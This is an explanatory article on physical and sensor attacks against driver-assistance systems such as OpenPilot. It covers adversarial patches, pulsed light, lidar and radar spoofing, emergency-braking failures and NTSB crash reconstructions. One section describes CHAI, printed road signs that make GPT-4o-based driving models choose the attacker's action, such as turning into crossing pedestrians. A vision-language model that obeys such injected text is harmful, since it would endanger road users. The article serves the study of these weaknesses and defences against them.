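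Guo, Sato and colleagues showed a physical attack on adaptive cruise control in 2023. They put a large patch on the back of a truck, and in simulation this made the car behind accelerate unsafely and hit the truck. The attacker does not need access to the victim's software but has to drive the truck in front of the victim's car.

The truck patch is also easy to see. Zhou and colleagues showed a picture of it to 30 people sitting in a parked car, and 80% said they would take control. That figure may overstate how many drivers would react in traffic, since the participants had spent the session looking for anything abnormal. The result is still a reason not to treat the truck patch and the attack on camera data as equally practical.

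### Repeating patterns and stereo cameras

OpenPilot's network learns to judge distance from the appearance of the scene. A stereo camera instead compares two images taken by lenses a short distance apart. A nearby object shifts more between the two images than a distant one, and this shift is called the disparity. The distance follows from

Z = fB ÷ d

where Z is the distance, f the focal length in pixels, B the separation between the lenses and d the disparity in pixels. The calculation is simple once the software has found the same point in both images. Repeating patterns make that matching step difficult, because one stripe looks much like the next.

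*DepthVanish* (2025) expresses the ambiguity as C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns). C measures how badly the point at position x in the left image matches the point shifted by d pixels in the right image. The pattern repeats every s pixels and n is any whole number, so matches one or more repeats apart look about equally good.

For a hypothetical camera with a focal length of 700 pixels and lenses 12 centimetres apart, an object 12 metres away has a disparity of 7 pixels. If the object's surface repeats every 3 pixels, the software may instead calculate a disparity of 4 pixels, which corresponds to 21 metres, or 10 pixels, which corresponds to 8.4 metres. The same 3-pixel error can therefore make the object appear 9 metres too far away but only 3.6 metres too close.

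Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, used simple repeating patterns to control the estimated depth of real obstacles. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, they could make obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. They traced the weakness to the way stereo cameras sample pixels and calibrate their two images. Deep-learning models that estimate depth from stereo images were similarly vulnerable.

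Researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made a driving system judge part of that vehicle to be closer than it was, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). In a real driving test, half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used autonomous-driving framework. The researchers also demonstrated the attack in the CARLA simulator at speeds up to 40 km/h. A car at that speed travels about 5.6 metres in half a second.

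A fence or another row of evenly spaced objects can cause the same kind of mistake without an attacker. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, told the University of Florida that this makes the mistake a safety problem as well as a security problem.

A repeating pattern doesn't always cause a large error, though. In an experiment reported in *DepthVanish*, the software estimated that a patch with a plainly repeated pattern was 7.1 metres away when it was 7 metres away. The paper distinguishes such local patches from earlier attacks that covered the entire image with repetitive noise. A patch has edges, which may give the software a reliable match that the pattern inside does not. *Illusion of Depth* shows that simple patterns can cause large errors on some systems, but not that every striped object will.

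An attacker can also confuse stereo matching with light. *DoubleStar* (2021) describes an attack in which the camera matches light from one source in the left image with light from another source in the right image, and so detects an object where there is none. In one real-world test, the light sources were 9 metres away, but the camera reported an object much nearer.

### Pulsed light and high-dynamic-range cameras

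A camera pointed at headlights on a dark road must capture very bright and very dark areas in the same image. Many cameras do this by taking several exposures in quick succession and combining them, a technique called temporal high-dynamic-range (HDR) imaging. The short exposures preserve detail in bright areas and the long ones in dark areas. The technique works only if the lighting stays much the same during the sequence.

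In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) broke that assumption with pulsed light. A pulse can reach one exposure and miss another, so the camera combines images that are lit differently. The result can be too bright or, surprisingly, too dark. Compared with steady light, the pulses caused extreme darkening in 50% of frames from an iPhone 16 Pro and 33.7% from a Wyze security camera. Other cameras mainly produced brighter images.

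Domeke and colleagues also tested comma.ai's device in a parked car, with the light 3 metres directly in front of its camera. A traffic cone became much darker in 23% of frames, and in the worst frame its contrast with the background fell by 90.8%. Before the attack, OpenPilot's screen showed a red blocked path when an object stood in front of the car. Under the pulsed light, it showed neither the red path nor the green one it displays when the way is clear.

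The missing path on the screen is worrying, but it doesn't establish that OpenPilot failed to detect the cone, because the researchers observed the display and exported camera images, not the system's internal perception or its plan. The light also affected objects differently. It made a pedestrian brighter and stand out more from the background, although glare and a dark band obscured part of the road.

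Distance and daylight limit the attack. In simulations, its effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres, which a car at 50 mph covers in less than half a second. Brightness changed by less than about 8% in daytime, but images at night could go almost black. A camera that did not use HDR also darkened in some tests, so bright pulses can disturb cameras in ways that don't depend on HDR.

### Phantoms, false echoes and tape

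A camera-based system can also misclassify a picture as a real object. In 2020, Ben Nassi and colleagues projected images of people and road signs, called phantoms, and commercial driver-assistance systems responded to some of them as if they were real. A system with a single camera has to infer depth from cues such as shape, size and position on the road, and a flat picture can supply all of these. The attack works without damaging the camera or altering its software. It usually causes needless braking, but a false road sign could instead change the speed the system treats as appropriate.

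Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, would not normally mistake a projected pedestrian for a solid body. It times how long each pulse takes to return and calculates the distance as

R = ct ÷ 2

where c is the speed of light and t the round-trip time. An error of 100 nanoseconds changes the distance by 15 metres, about as much as the camera attack did on the Lexus. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, describe lidar spoofing as injecting false points into the sensor's data. An attacker does this by sending light that the sensor accepts as an echo. False echoes can create an obstacle, but they can also displace the real ones and hide it. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues examined such removal attacks in 2023.

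Car radar typically sends a radio signal whose frequency rises steadily. By the time the echo returns, the outgoing signal has reached a higher frequency, and the radar calculates distance from the difference between the two. A false signal with a different delay therefore makes the radar measure a different distance. The radar also measures relative speed from the Doppler shift in the echo's frequency, so a convincing false vehicle needs a plausible speed as well as a plausible position. Komissarov and Wool studied spoofing of this kind of radar in 2021.

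Radar spoofing matters more than lidar spoofing for the Level 2 cars discussed here. Many of these cars already combine a camera with radar, whereas Zhou and colleagues consider lidar too expensive for such cars.

An attacker who can touch the car may be able to deceive a lidar or camera without sending it any signal. *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) describes a "perspective-shift" attack, presented by researchers from Munich at the VehicleSec 2026 conference, that uses tape over the sensor. If a covering bends the incoming light, the sensor will assign that light to the wrong direction. A lidar could then measure the right distance but put the object in the wrong place. The attacker needs to touch the outside of the car only briefly, but has to do this to each targeted car. Laskov gives no success rate, so the attack is hard to compare with the others.

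### How camera and radar can average an error in

Radar should help against a printed or digital patch, because it does not see the pattern. But much depends on what the software does when the two sensors disagree. In its simplest form, sensor fusion combines their distance estimates as a weighted average:

Combined distance = w × camera distance + (1 − w) × radar distance

The weight w depends on each sensor's expected reliability. Suppose the lead vehicle is 40 metres away and the radar measures this correctly, but an attack makes the camera report 55 metres. With equal weights, the combined estimate is 47.5 metres. If the camera's weight is 0.2, the estimate is still 43 metres. Averaging reduces the error but doesn't identify the camera as wrong.

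Zhou and colleagues found much the same when they added a simulated radar to their test platform. Combining the sensors reduced the error under attack, but the car still hit the lead vehicle. They also note that some production systems give more weight to the camera. With a camera weight of 0.8, the estimate in the example would be 52 metres.

The Kalman filter used for fusion also tracks the estimate over time. It usually assumes that measurement errors are random and average out to zero, but the attack pushes the distance in one direction over many frames. A small, steady error can look like a real change in the gap. Zhou and colleagues offer this as one explanation but did not isolate it in an experiment. It is more convincing for a slowly growing error than for a sudden 15-metre disagreement.

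A system could instead compare the readings before combining them and reject any that doesn't match the others. With only two sensors, it would still have to choose which reading to reject. Always using the shorter distance would protect against attacks that make a gap look longer than it is, but it would make the car brake for objects that aren't there. Requiring both sensors to detect an object would prevent some needless braking, but the car might miss a real object that only one sensor detected.

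Domeke and colleagues point out that a corrupted camera can keep sending valid image files without reporting a fault, so the system may continue to rely on its data instead of rejecting it. They did not test sensor fusion. Radar also can't fully replace a camera, because it can't read signs or detect the colour of a traffic light.

### Text signs and language models

Some experimental driving systems use vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. Attackers can also mislead these systems with text on a sign, which the model may treat as an instruction instead of as part of the scene. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

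Burbano and colleagues tested their method, CHAI, on DriveLM, a research framework in which a model answers a series of questions about a road scene before choosing an action. CHAI searches for wording and a visual appearance that make the model give the attacker's chosen answer. The attacker can observe only the model's outputs, but knows its task and standing instructions.

Against OpenAI's GPT-4o, CHAI succeeded in 81.78% of cases on the images used to design the signs and 81.92% on new images. Without a sign, the model gave the attacker's answer in only 2.08% of cases. On the same new images, the smaller InternVL model gave that answer in 51.25% of cases with a sign and 33.08% without one, which means that much of its apparent failure rate was unrelated to the attack. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was easier to mislead because it was better at reading the signs.

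In one example from The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*, GPT-4o first chose to brake for possible collisions with pedestrians or other vehicles. With a misleading sign in view, it chose to turn left, although people were crossing the road. In another test, on a small robotic car, GPT-4o recognised that moving forward could cause a collision but followed the sign anyway. A printed sign on the obstacle ahead produced the answer the attacker wanted in 87.76% of cases, compared with 4.28% without it.

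These results don't yet describe cars on sale, because Burbano and colleagues used general-purpose models in a research framework, not a carmaker's driving system. They scored DriveLM's answers on sets of images rather than complete drives, and did not test whether a production car would carry out the chosen action or whether another function would stop it. The attack also needs a model that treats written words as a reason to act. OpenPilot 0.11's driving policy, for comparison, produces no written answer.

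## How a false perception spreads from one function to others

If cruise control acts on an overestimate of the distance to the vehicle ahead and causes a collision, one function has failed by itself. Driver assistance can also fail through function interaction, in which functions together produce a failure that none would produce alone. This is a case of what software engineers call feature interaction.

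The idea of feature interaction comes from telephone networks. Call waiting alerts someone already on the phone to a second caller, while call forwarding can send that caller to another number. Each feature worked on its own, but neither specification covered what should happen when a subscriber had both.

A rough test of whether a hazard comes from one function or from an interaction is to imagine the same situation with only one function switched on and the driver doing the rest. If the hazard remains, that function's failure is enough to explain it. If the hazard disappears whichever function runs alone, the functions have interacted. This matters for repairs because engineers can fix a faulty component by comparing it with its specification, but in an interaction every function may pass its own tests, and the fault lies in how they work together.

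An attack on perception usually involves both a component error and a hazardous interaction between functions. The network's estimate is wrong, which is the component error, but the functions that receive it may respond as their designers intended.

### Four routes from one function to another

An error can spread through shared data, the car's own movement, an actuator that receives competing commands, or the rules that switch functions on and off.

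In *WIP: End-to-End Analysis of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering Systems*, Liang, Jiao and colleagues (2021) traced an error through shared data. They simulated a version of OpenPilot in which one network predicted the lane lines, a confidence score for each line, a driving path and the lead vehicle. The planner steered close to the midpoint between the lines when confidence was high, and relied more on the predicted path, its backup, when confidence was low.

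In a study by Liang and colleagues, confidence in both lane lines dropped sharply as the car approached a dirty-looking road patch. The planner then relied more on the predicted path, but the patch had bent that too, and the car drifted more than a metre. The predicted path failed as a backup because it came from the same network and image as the lane lines. The lead-vehicle estimate also came from that network, so one patch might disturb both steering and following, although the study covered only steering.

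By the rough test above, this kind of common-cause failure is a borderline case, because a cruise control that acts on a false distance can cause a collision on its own. Sharing the input also means that any warning or braking function using the same false distance no longer protects against the collision.

In the second kind of interaction, one function's action creates a situation that another can't handle. Suppose cruise control overestimates the distance to a slow vehicle on a bend and keeps the car at 50 mph instead of slowing it to 30 mph. To stay in its lane, the car needs a sideways acceleration of v²/r, where v is its speed and r is the radius of the bend. If the radius is 150 metres, the car needs 1.2 m/s² at 30 mph but 3.3 m/s² at 50 mph. Lane centering may detect the lane accurately and still be unable to steer sharply enough.

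Functions can also send competing commands to one actuator. A false distance may lead cruise control to accelerate while the driver is braking, so an arbitration rule has to choose between them. In the simulator used for the cruise-control attack, Zhou and colleagues ranked emergency braking first, the driver second and cruise control third. A fixed order resolves every conflict, but it can favor the wrong command. In that simulator, emergency braking for a nonexistent obstacle would override a driver who could see that the road was empty.

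Finally, one function can switch off or suppress another, as in the cars that turn off emergency braking when the assistance system is on. The driver may not notice until another function makes a mistake that emergency braking would have caught. Suppression can also be a precaution. In Zhou and colleagues' simulator, cruise control disengages when emergency braking or the driver takes over, so it can't work against the brakes.

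### When the same command becomes unsafe

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas set out in a 2013 primer, looks for situations in which a command would be unsafe, even if nothing in the car is broken. For example, accelerating is harmless on an empty road but dangerous close behind a slower vehicle. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as a collision, and the hazardous states that could lead to them, such as following too closely. They then draw the system as a set of controllers that give commands and receive feedback. For each command, they ask when it would be unsafe to give it, leave it out, mistime it or apply it for the wrong length of time.

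Zhou and colleagues timed their cruise-control attack using a rule that came from this kind of analysis. The table shows the rule for headway times above and below the safe limit.

| Headway time | Closing on the lead vehicle? | Is acceleration hazardous? |
|---|---|---|
| At or below the limit | No | No |
| At or below the limit | Yes | Yes: risk of a forward collision |
| Above the limit | No | No |
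| Above the limit | Yes | No |

A "No" applies only to that moment, because a car that keeps accelerating at a short headway will soon start closing on the vehicle ahead, and further acceleration then becomes hazardous.

A false distance makes the system act as if it were in a different situation. A car travelling at 50 mph, 20 metres behind a vehicle travelling at 30 mph, has a headway time of 0.9 seconds, so accelerating is hazardous. If the network adds 38 metres to the distance, the largest error that Chen and colleagues simulated, the calculated headway becomes 2.6 seconds, and accelerating appears acceptable under a two-second limit.

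Steering can be analysed in the same way. Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues (2022), in *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System*, treat steering left as unsafe when the car is within 0.1 metres of the left edge of its lane and above a threshold speed, which they set between 20 and 35 mph. The rule for steering right mirrors this. Their rules don't consider what is in the next lane, but adding a vehicle alongside extends the analysis:

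| Distance to the left lane edge | Vehicle alongside on the left? | Effect of steering further left at speed |
|---|---|---|
| More than 0.1 m | No | No immediate hazard |
| More than 0.1 m | Yes | No immediate hazard, but less room for error |
| 0.1 m or less | No | Lane departure |
| 0.1 m or less | Yes | Lane departure and a likely side collision |

A vehicle alongside also affects whether it is safe to steer around an obstacle deliberately. Steering left around a stopped car may be the safest action if the next lane is empty and the most dangerous if it isn't. A lane-centering function that tracks only lane lines can't distinguish these situations.

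Each extra yes-or-no condition doubles the number of combinations for every command. Ten conditions produce 1,024, so engineers automate the search for the dangerous ones.

### Corrupted commands at dangerous moments

Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues used their table of unsafe situations to decide when to corrupt the acceleration, braking and steering commands that OpenPilot sent to the car. They did not alter the perception data.

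The experiments used OpenPilot 0.8.9 in the CARLA simulator, with the car approaching a slower vehicle at 60 mph. Of the 1,440 runs, 1,201 (83.4%) led to a hazard, meaning that the car followed too closely, stopped completely with no vehicle ahead, or left the lane. The system gave no warning in 1,197 of those cases (99.7%). Only 641 runs ended in an accident. The table shows the results for each type of corrupted command, with 240 runs per row.

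| Corrupted command | Runs with a hazard | Runs with an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 160 | 160 |
| Brake | 231 | 0 |
| Steer left | 90 | 1 |
| Steer right | 240 | 240 |
| Accelerate and steer | 240 | 240 |
| Brake and steer | 240 | 0 |

The commands to steer left and right were mirror images, but steering left caused one accident and steering right caused 240. The researchers attribute the difference to the road, which curved left, and to the car's starting lane, which was closer to the right guardrail. The braking results show why the hazard rate differs from a crash rate. A car that stops in its lane for no reason is in danger from the traffic behind, even if nothing hits it.

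Timing mattered for acceleration too. In one set of runs, false acceleration caused no hazard until about 24 seconds into the drive, however long it lasted. When the researchers randomized the start time and duration, 39.8% of 14,400 runs across all command types led to a hazard. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the random attacks also used different command values.

The simulation included an alert driver who responded after 2.5 seconds, but false steering to the right caused a hazard after 1.4 seconds on average. The simulation omitted emergency braking and the checks made by OpenPilot's interface device. The forward collision warning never sounded, because OpenPilot's braking output stayed below the threshold that triggers it. A warning that depends on planned braking can stay silent even when the car is dangerously close to the vehicle ahead.

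The hazard analysis also applies to perception attacks, because an unsafe acceleration has the same effect whether it starts with a false distance or a corrupted command. The analysis can't show whether a false perception would produce an unsafe acceleration command.

### False distance and false curvature in OpenPilot

In April 2025, Chen and colleagues published the main study to examine perception errors in steering and speed control together. They ran OpenPilot 0.9.7 in a closed loop with MetaDrive, the simulator comma.ai uses for OpenPilot, and changed the network's output directly instead of displaying a patch.

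The car travelled at 50 mph on a dry highway and started either 60 or 230 metres behind the lead vehicle. There were six traffic scenarios, based on a US government list of common situations before a crash. Before introducing any errors, the researchers ran each scenario 20 times:

| Traffic ahead | Runs with a hazard | Runs with an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Lead vehicle holds 30 mph | 1 | 0 |
| Lead vehicle speeds up from 30 to 40 mph | 1 | 0 |
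| Lead vehicle slows from 40 to 30 mph | 2 | 1 |
| Lead vehicle at 30 mph suddenly brakes to a stop | 10 | 10 |
| Another vehicle cuts in | 2 | 1 |
| The nearer of two vehicles ahead changes lane | 3 | 0 |

Even without an attack, OpenPilot had an accident in half the runs with a sudden stop. The problem was worst on curves, where the car arrived too fast and had too little distance left to brake, despite a collision warning.

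Its ordinary driving was also uneven. Behind a vehicle holding 30 mph, it slowed from 49 to 21 mph in 4.7 seconds. In the scenario with a slowing lead vehicle, it came within 0.07 metres of a lane line. Chen and colleagues see this as poor coordination between lane centering and cruise control, particularly on curves.

They then introduced three types of error. The first made the lead vehicle seem farther away. It added 10 metres once the real distance fell below 80 metres, 15 metres below 25 metres and 38 metres below 20 metres. The second changed the curvature of the planned path by 3% while the car crossed the area of an imagined road patch. Curvature is one divided by the turning radius, and this change corresponded to a steering adjustment of up to 10°. The third combined the first two. They repeated every combination ten times, for a total of 360 runs.

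Without emergency braking, a simulated driver or any other safety intervention, all 360 attacked runs ended in an accident, compared with 12 of the 120 unattacked runs. The study counts leaving the lane as an accident, so the car didn't necessarily hit anything. The false values clearly made a difference, but the sudden-stop scenario was a poor test of them because OpenPilot failed it half the time even without an attack.

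A false distance to the lead vehicle caused a forward collision in 82.5% of the runs that tested it. OpenPilot made the problem worse at very short range, because at about 2 metres the network could no longer detect the lead vehicle and the car accelerated into it.

The other 21 of the 120 false-distance runs (17.5%) ended in a lane departure or side collision, although the researchers had not altered the steering output. Chen and colleagues attribute these outcomes to excessive speed on curves and to lane changes made to avoid a forward collision after another vehicle cut in, but they don't say how many runs each cause explains. The simulated driver was switched off, so OpenPilot must have made the lane changes itself.

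This is the clearest experimental example of an error spreading through the car's movement. The researchers changed only the distance value, so a shared false input can't explain the lane departures. Independent emergency braking, which acts only on speed, prevented these accidents as well as the forward collisions. A real patch might alter several of the network's outputs at once, so the 17.5% is not an estimate of how often the effects of a physical attack would spread from speed control to steering.

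False curvature led to a lane departure or side collision in every run and never to a forward collision, so the error did not spread in the other direction. However, a car can leave its lane in about a second and usually takes longer to reach the vehicle ahead, so the first accident may have happened before a forward collision could develop.

### The Mountain View crash

In a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, on 23 March 2018, a steering error affected speed control without an attacker. A Tesla Model X was using Autopilot on a highway when it steered into a gore, the paved triangle between the main lanes and an exit lane. It hit a crash attenuator, a device that cushions the end of a concrete barrier, and the driver died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the final seconds from the car's data. The table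 is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020).

| Time before impact | Distance to the attenuator | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 6 s | More than 171 m | The car followed another vehicle at 64 to 66 mph, about 25 m behind it. The driver had set a cruise speed of 75 mph. |
| 5.9 s | 171 m | Lane centering began steering left, towards the gore. |
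| 3.9 s | 114 m | The car was fully inside the gore. Cruise control no longer detected a lead vehicle and began accelerating from 61.9 mph. |
| 0 s | 0 m | The car hit the attenuator at 70.8 mph. |

The NTSB concluded that the vision software had failed to predict the path of the lane, but could not establish exactly why. Paint on the right-hand edge of the gore had worn away in places. Tesla's engineers thought the system had probably lost its lane prediction briefly, found a stronger line on the left side of the gore, or both. According to GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash*, the car detected a "right high-confidence lane line" again about 3.5 seconds before impact. By then it was already near the middle of the gore, so the system's high confidence in the line was not evidence that the car was in a real lane.

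A dashcam recording confirms that the vehicle ahead had stayed in the proper lane, so it was no longer in front of the Tesla. With no vehicle to follow, cruise control returned to the set speed, as designed. The acceleration meets the definition of function interaction because lane centering would not have accelerated the car if the driver had been controlling the speed, and cruise control would still have had a vehicle to follow if the driver had been steering correctly.

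The interaction made the crash worse, but the crash would probably have happened without it. At a constant 61.9 mph, the car would have reached the attenuator about 0.2 seconds later. The increase to 70.8 mph raised the car's kinetic energy by about 31%.

Cruise control's acceleration also shows a limit of the table above. At 114 metres and 61.9 mph, the headway to the attenuator was 4.1 seconds, so the table would not yet have classified acceleration as hazardous. Because the attenuator was stationary, the time to collision was also 4.1 seconds. A rule based only on headway and whether the gap is closing gives too little weight to a stationary obstacle.

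The driver took no action in the final seconds. The NTSB included his lack of response in the probable cause, and attributed it to likely distraction by a phone game and overreliance on Autopilot. The car had steered left in what appeared to be the same place on 27 February and 19 March, and he had corrected it within two seconds both times. The steering error alone had therefore not been enough to cause a crash.

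The forward collision warning and emergency braking used some of the same sensors as Autopilot. Both remained available throughout despite the lane error, but neither responded. Tesla had designed them to detect vehicles ahead, and the attenuator was not a vehicle. US government tests at the time also used only vehicle-shaped targets, at speeds of up to 45 mph.

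## Why emergency braking can fail to prevent the crash

Failures like the one in Mountain View matter because they weaken the best argument that perception attacks are harmless. The argument is that a patch or an altered image may make cruise control follow too closely or lane centering steer towards an obstacle, but a separate emergency braking function will predict the collision and brake shortly before it happens. Emergency braking can brake harder than OpenPilot's cruise control and its commands take priority, so on this view the attack causes an abrupt stop at worst.

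Emergency braking can prevent the crash only if it is switched on, measures the distance correctly, recognises the object as something to brake for and starts early enough. Braking also has to remedy the error, which is doubtful when the car is steering out of its lane. Researchers and crash investigators have seen each of these conditions fail.

### Braking in stages

The emergency braking system that Chen and colleagues built for their simulations compares the time to collision with three thresholds, each equal to the car's speed v, in metres per second, divided by a fixed number. The system applies 90% of the braking force when the time to collision falls below v ÷ 3.8, 95% below v ÷ 5.8, and full force below v ÷ 9.8.

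The fixed numbers make sense as decelerations. A car travelling at speed v takes v ÷ a seconds to stop at a constant deceleration a, so the first stage begins when the time to collision is shorter than a stop at 3.8 m/s² would take. Full braking begins when it is also shorter than a stop at 9.8 m/s², roughly the limit of good tyres on a dry road. The rule is cautious because a braking car takes longer than the time to collision to cover the gap. For a stationary obstacle, each stage begins at twice the distance needed to stop at that deceleration.

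The table shows the true gap at which each stage would begin in the earlier example, where a car at 50 mph is behind a vehicle at 30 mph and the gap closes at 8.9 m/s.

| Stage | Time to collision at 50 mph | True gap, distance correct | True gap, distance reads 10 m too long | True gap, distance reads 38 m too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% braking | 5.9 s | 52.6 m | 42.6 m | 14.6 m |
| 95% braking | 3.9 s | 34.5 m | 24.5 m | Not before impact |
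| Full braking | 2.3 s | 20.4 m | 10.4 m | Not before impact |

These figures are calculated on the assumption that both vehicles hold their speeds until the stage begins and that the system has the exact closing speed.

When the system measures the distance correctly, it starts braking at a gap of about 53 metres. If it overestimates the distance by 10 metres, it starts braking about 1.1 seconds later. At a true gap of 20 metres, the car should already be braking fully, but if the system overestimates the gap by 38 metres, it measures 58 metres, calculates a time to collision of 6.5 seconds and doesn't brake at all.

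A car that starts braking late can still avoid a crash. Braking at 8 m/s² would remove the closing speed in 1.1 seconds and use only 5 metres of the gap, so a car that began braking at 43 metres would have plenty of room. Even 14.6 metres would be enough if the brakes responded at once.

The arithmetic leaves out cruise control, which keeps adjusting the speed during the approach. If it slows the car, but not enough, the closing speed falls while the system still overestimates the distance, so the calculated time to collision can stay high until the cars touch. For example, a car travelling at 34 mph, 6 metres behind a vehicle at 30 mph, has a true time to collision of 3.4 seconds, which would start the first stage. If the system overestimates the distance by 38 metres, it calculates almost 25 seconds.

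### Shared and independent sensing

Chen and colleagues ran the false-distance attacks with emergency braking as the only safeguard. Emergency braking prevented 23 of 120 accidents (19.17%) when it used the same false distance as cruise control, and all 120 when it had a correct distance from an independent source.

With the shared distance, emergency braking also activated in only 19.17% of the runs. It seems to have failed by staying inactive, since the brakes were strong enough whenever it used them. Lane departures and side collisions disappeared with the shared distance, but 97 runs still ended in a forward collision, only two fewer than without emergency braking.

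Zhou and colleagues made a similar comparison for their attack on camera images. Their simulations also included an alert driver who reacted after 2.5 seconds and OpenPilot's limit checks on commands. The table therefore gives the results of Chen and colleagues with and without those safeguards. Each figure is the share of crashes prevented.

| Experiment | Emergency braking off | Shared sensing | Independent sensing |
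|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, emergency braking alone | 0% | 19.17% | 100% |
| Chen and colleagues, with driver and command checks | 45.00% | 50.83% | 100% |
| Zhou and colleagues, with driver and command checks | 17.4% | 17.4% | 51.3% |

In Zhou and colleagues' study, emergency braking that shared the attacked camera prevented no more crashes than having emergency braking switched off. The driver and the command checks accounted for the 17.4% prevention rate.

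Another experiment separated the false perception from the driving it caused. The researchers recorded the car's control commands under attack, then replayed them in new runs with unaltered images. The car repeated cruise control's mistakes, but emergency braking could now measure the distance correctly. The safeguards prevented 65.5% of the collisions instead of 17.4%. Most of the attack's success against the safeguards therefore depended on deceiving emergency braking as well as cruise control.

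### Why independent braking worked better in one simulator

Both studies support using an independent sensor, but their results differ on how much it helps. It prevented every crash in the study by Chen and colleagues but only about half in the study by Zhou and colleagues, even though emergency braking activated in every run of the second study.

Zhou and colleagues attribute their collisions to the gradual attack, which changes the car's speed and distance so slowly that emergency braking starts too late. Time to collision does stay long in a slow approach. A car 8 metres behind another and closing at 1 m/s, for example, still has 8 seconds left. Chen and colleagues instead added errors in steps, which may have produced more abrupt driving and an earlier response.

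This explanation is probably incomplete. A car that approaches slowly needs very little braking, so an independent emergency braking system should still be able to prevent contact even if it activates late. The gradual error would cause a crash only if combined with something else, such as sudden acceleration at short range or a delay in the brakes.

Speed is one possible reason emergency braking fails to prevent the crash. Zhou and colleagues ran their attacks at 60 mph, while Chen and colleagues used 50 mph. A full stop from 60 mph takes 44% more distance. Zhou and colleagues had checked their emergency braking in 500 test runs, and it prevented every collision, but the fastest run was at 58 km/h (36 mph).

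The software and simulators differed too. Chen and colleagues used a newer version of OpenPilot, which they found keeps a larger following distance, so emergency braking would have had more distance in which to slow the car.

The braking thresholds can't account for the gap. Zhou and colleagues give the first threshold as v ÷ 2.8, which should make the car brake earlier than v ÷ 3.8. At 60 mph, it would make the car brake about a second before the collision warning, so the 2.8 may be a misprint. Neither team varied the shape of the error, the speed and the simulator separately. The 100% and 51.3% figures come from two particular set-ups, and a real car's result could fall outside that range.

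### Ten collisions in a Toyota Camry

Independent emergency braking also failed on a real car. In a 2021 workshop paper, Sato, Chen and the rest of the Dirty Road Patch team described trials with a 2019 Toyota Camry on which they had installed OpenPilot. OpenPilot provided lane centering, adaptive cruise control and lane departure warning, while Toyota's own system still provided forward collision warning and emergency braking.

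The researchers drove on a little-used dead-end road at about 28 mph, the lowest speed at which OpenPilot would engage on that car. Cardboard boxes next to the lane stood in for a barrier or oncoming traffic. The researchers simulated the patch through trace injection, which meant recording false lane-detection outputs in a simulation at the same speed and feeding them into the running system. They made ten runs with the attack and ten without it, all in daytime.

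The Camry hit the boxes in all ten attacked runs, five times with its front and five times with its side. In the ten normal runs it never touched them. The safeguards responded as follows:

- Lane departure warning never sounded, because it used the same false lane lines as lane centering.
- Adaptive cruise control did not slow the car, because it detected no lead vehicle.
- Forward collision warning sounded in five of the ten attacked runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact.
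- Emergency braking never activated.

At 28 mph, a car covers 5.8 metres in 0.46 seconds. Even if the Camry had started braking at 8 m/s² at the moment of the warning, it would still have hit the boxes at about 18 mph. A driver with a reaction time of 2.5 seconds would not have begun to respond before impact.

The team suggests that Toyota's system brakes only when a collision is extremely likely, as the car's manual indicates. A system tuned this way avoids needless emergency stops but reacts late. The rule that Chen and colleagues simulated brakes much earlier. At 28 mph, it would start braking 3.3 seconds before the car hit an obstacle in its path and brake fully from 1.3 seconds before impact. Their 100% result may therefore be due as much to early braking as to the independent sensor.

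The team injected the error instead of putting a patch on the road, so the trials can't show that a full-size patch would have produced the same false lane lines in a moving car. The evidence for that step comes from the paper road and the simulations. But the injection did not touch Toyota's sensors, so false camera input was not the reason emergency braking stayed inactive.

The boxes are a more serious problem because emergency braking systems are generally designed to detect vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, and cardboard reflects radar weakly. The Camry's system may not have treated the boxes as something to brake for. The collision warning sounded in half the runs, so the system detected them at least some of the time, but a warning may require less certainty than braking. A parked car in the same position might have produced a different result.

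The boxes also stood outside the lane, so they were not in the car's path until it swerved. A system that braked for every object beside the lane would be unusable on a road with parked cars or barriers. Emergency braking therefore has to wait until the car is clearly heading for the object, which leaves little time to brake. The same problem would arise with a more realistic obstacle, and it applies to every attack that steers a car sideways into something.

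Ten runs is also a small sample. If emergency braking normally activated in a quarter of such cases, there would still be about a 6% chance of it staying inactive in all ten runs. To support its result, the team cites a 60% failure rate for emergency braking in popular car models, but the cited article is about pedestrians, so it is weak evidence about boxes or barriers.

### A model car in front of a Lexus

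In the Lexus trial by Zhou and colleagues, the obstacle was a mock car directly ahead, so its position was not a problem. Emergency braking was active, and its warning came 1.5 to 2.2 seconds before the Lexus hit the mock car.

That was less than the 2.5-second reaction time the researchers assume for drivers, but it should have been enough for the car to stop. At 28 mph, a stop at 8 m/s² takes about 1.6 seconds and 10 metres. If the Lexus had braked that hard from the moment of the warning, it would have stopped before reaching the mock car. It must have braked later or more gently, or not at all. Zhou and colleagues don't report the braking force or the speed at impact, so it's unclear which of these happened.

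The mock car was a frame of plastic pipe with a picture of a car's rear attached. OpenPilot, which relies on the camera image, recognised it as a vehicle. A factory system that also checks for a strong radar echo might not have. Both trials with real cars used lightweight substitutes for the obstacle because the researchers expected to hit it. The trials show that a car can crash with its emergency braking switched on, but not how often it would hit a real vehicle.

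### Two Ford crashes without an attack

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two fatal crashes in 2024 in which nothing had interfered with the sensors. In each, a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, hit a stationary car at night.

| | San Antonio, Texas | Philadelphia, Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|
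| Date | 24 February 2024 | 3 March 2024 |
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph | 72.4 mph |
| Speed limit | 70 mph | 45 mph, in a work zone |
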